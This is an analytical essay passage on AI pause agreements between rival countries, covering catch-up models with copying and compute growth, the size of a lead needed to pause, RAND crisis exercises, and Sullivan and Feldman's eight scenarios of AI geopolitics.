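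The model has a leader and a follower. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader, which is easier when the leader has more to copy. In the simplest version, its own research gains a fixed amount *a* each month and copying closes a fixed share *c* of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when the gap is *G*, the follower draws level after

T = ln(1 + cG/a)/c months,

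where ln is the natural logarithm.

If the gap is 100 units, and each month the follower gains 3.4 units from its own research and 13.3 percent of the remaining gap from copying, it starts out gaining 16.7 units a month. At that speed it would catch up in six months. Once it has closed half the gap, copying brings in half as much, and the follower gains only about ten units a month. It closes the first 50 units in less than four months and the other 50 in about eight. So a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted.

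Gan assumed the 12-month catch-up time. Both that figure and the six-month lag come from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated how much copying would make them consistent. In the full model, in which AI speeds up its own research, copying has to account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research then only matches what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its computing power.

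That looks too low for China, which has about a seventh of America's computing capacity. Under Gan's formula, a follower with a seventh of the leader's computing power would take about ten months to catch up if it copied nothing, and less if it copied anything. National totals are only a rough guide, since neither country uses all its chips for research. With equal computing power and no copying, the follower would need 4.4 months, which is less than the six-month lag because chips have become more plentiful since the leader made the same progress.

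Catch-up time also falls during the pause because computing power doubles every six months. In Gan's main example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time a country that discovers cheating has to restart its own programme before the cheating country overtakes it.

Gan then adds a choice between keeping the agreement and cheating. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without a response. If the rival catches it in time, both race. Cheating is no better than keeping the agreement once the chance of getting caught reaches 32 percent. The inspections needed to reach that level become more expensive as catch-up time falls. In the example, they cost more than the agreement is worth once the time to respond drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the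 pause.

| Relation between the two countries | Time to respond at the start | After 24 months | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, 81% of its progress from copying | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| Follower six months behind, 41% from copying | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| Follower six months behind, no copying, equal computing power | 4.4 months | 1.2 months | Never starts |
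| Equal AI and computing power, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never starts |
| Equal AI and computing power, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | Month 12.4 |

On these assumptions, near-parity usually makes restraint harder, because the closer rivals are in computing power, the sooner one can overtake the other by cheating. This makes inspections more important. Halving their cost would extend the main example's agreement to month 31.8 and allow an agreement to begin even if the follower had equal computing power. Institutional delay would shorten the agreement, which would last only until month 10.9 if the country that discovered cheating needed two months to restart development.

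These dates should not be used as forecasts. Gan says no evidence guides the values the two governments place on survival and control. The payoffs also assume milder dangers than the rest of the model, in which a full race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With those dangers included, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4, because before then the leader would rather let a cheat advance than return to such a risky race. With a 32 percent chance of detection, cheating would also succeed about two-thirds of the time, which many governments would find unacceptable. The more reliable result is that, if computing power keeps growing, the time to respond can shrink even while the gap in AI stays fixed.

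Gan models AI capability but not its conversion into economic or military power. The model treats the leader's position as lost once a secret programme overtakes its frozen AI, even though in the main example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If the cheat needed another year to turn its better AI into weapons, and the other country could respond during that year, the time to respond after 24 months would be nearly 18 months instead of 5.7. For a cyberattack, conversion might add only a few weeks. The time conversion takes could therefore make a pause much easier to keep for some uses of AI but hardly easier for others.

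### How large a lead is enough

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI companies should slow down to make their systems safer. But he thought how much they could slow down would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", as Qian quotes him. If democracies slowed by more than that lead, he argued, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He concluded that democracies should keep the lead as large as possible to have more room to slow down.

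Qian objects that, without a figure for a sufficient lead, the policy becomes "the larger, the better", and a government that always wants a bigger lead never slows down. Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because Americans worry about Chinese advantages that matter little over the length of a pause. Talent is one example, since of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at such institutions in 2025. China's supposed advantage in data is also doubtful, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content and both countries' companies train largely on the same internet.

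Gan's distinction between calendar lag and catch-up time makes Amodei's limit more precise. If the follower depends heavily on copying, a leader six months ahead could stop for 12 months before being overtaken. In Gan's main example, the leader could indefinitely avoid being overtaken by devoting about 0.9 percent of its computing power to improving its AI, compared with 50 percent at full speed, though it would eventually have almost no time to respond to a surprise. But a leader facing a follower with equal computing power could stop for only 4.4 months. So the leader may be able to slow down more or less than the six-month lag alone suggests.

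The same model also suggests that a lead is large enough for a pause if the rival would need longer to catch up than the leader would need to notice the rival's advance and respond. For example, a country that could detect a surge in three months and restart development in two would need a catch-up time of more than five months. This does not fully answer Qian's objection, because a government that fears defeat will want a margin for error, and neither detection time nor catch-up time is known accurately. But it gives officials something to measure besides test scores. Better inspections and a quicker restart could reduce the lead a country needs, and could be cheaper than increasing the lead.

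A larger lead can also make the rival more afraid. Export controls that lengthen China's catch-up time give America more room to pause, but Chinese leaders might see them as preparation for dominance and become less willing to agree to a pause. In Gan's main example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 percent. These figures, and therefore the case for pausing alone, depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from its rival's AI. If it doesn't, the chance of catastrophe after the leader pauses alone is 94 percent.

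### Crisis exercises

No government has faced such a decision with AI as powerful as these models assume, so the research organization RAND has people act it out in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Players receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis for American security and a sign of where AI may be heading (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials that advises the president on how to respond, and someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion.

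Rich Girven of RAND reported that his team had run 52 of these exercises, using nine scenarios, and that players had spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours in them. Each exercise lasts two hours, so the average run had about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which players had to deal with AI systems that threatened critical infrastructure. The players wanted three things in place before such a crisis: the ability to analyze AI and cyber incidents rapidly, infrastructure better able to withstand attacks, and a detailed response plan. Officials can't rebuild an electricity grid or train a response team during a crisis.

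Another exercise, Intelligence Rising, lets players explore longer paths of AI development. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years. It reports that AI races were destabilizing, that cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests were hard to align with governments'.

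Such exercises are good at exposing options nobody had considered, or showing that officials lack a plan. They are much weaker evidence about how often near-parity would lead to war. The designers decide how fast AI improves and what an attack would achieve, so a game in which a small lead wins the war can't show that a small lead would do so in reality. Players also know that nobody will die, and two hours is far too short for them to experience the pressures of a long arms race. Repeating a scenario 50 times can reveal common reactions, but it doesn't make the scenario more realistic.

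Researchers could use the games to study conversion by varying only how long it takes. Some groups might face a rival whose new weapons would be ready in six months, and others a rival that needed five years. If the groups facing the slower rival chose sabotage less often, this would suggest that delay calms decision-makers, at least in a game. If they chose it more often, the extra time to plan an attack might be outweighing the lower urgency.

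### Planning for eight futures

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the American government, describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay republished by the website Kritik Bakis. The worlds come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether superintelligence is achievable, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is really racing for the most advanced AI. The essay contains no simulation or forecast.

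| Superintelligence achievable? | Copying | China racing? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Hard | Yes | An arms race to reach and secure superintelligence first |
| Yes | Hard | No | The United States stands alone |
| Yes | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreads to many countries and groups |
| Yes | Easy | No | The United States has a brief period alone |
| No | Hard | Yes | A long, grinding innovation race |
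| No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead |
| No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI around the world |
| No | Easy | No | A contest over deployment, as with 5G mobile networks |

Sullivan and Feldman want officials to choose the world they consider most likely, test each policy against it, and check that the policy would not be disastrous in the others. They also recommend watching for signs of which world is emerging, such as how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities. The advice is sensible because it makes people state the assumptions behind their policies. Someone who wants a state-led crash programme, for example, usually assumes that superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy.

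In the worlds where the United States reaches superintelligence first, Sullivan and Feldman expect Washington to have to choose whether to stop others from getting it. This is the commitment problem as China would face it. If China thought the United States might use a period when only it had superintelligence to block China permanently, China would have a reason to act before that period began. Sullivan and Feldman think a mutual agreement to slow down would be fragile in an all-out race, because the two countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and each could gain by cheating. They think an agreement would be more viable where copying is easy, because both countries would then fear the technology reaching terrorists and rogue states.

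The three questions leave out conversion time, the time it takes to turn AI capability into military power, although it could change the policy in several of the worlds. Suppose superintelligence is achievable and easy to copy, and China is not yet racing. If America could put it to military use within weeks, even a brief lead might let America block China, so China would have every reason to prevent that lead. But if the first decisive weapon took five years to build, China could copy the AI and start building its own weapon long before the American one was ready.
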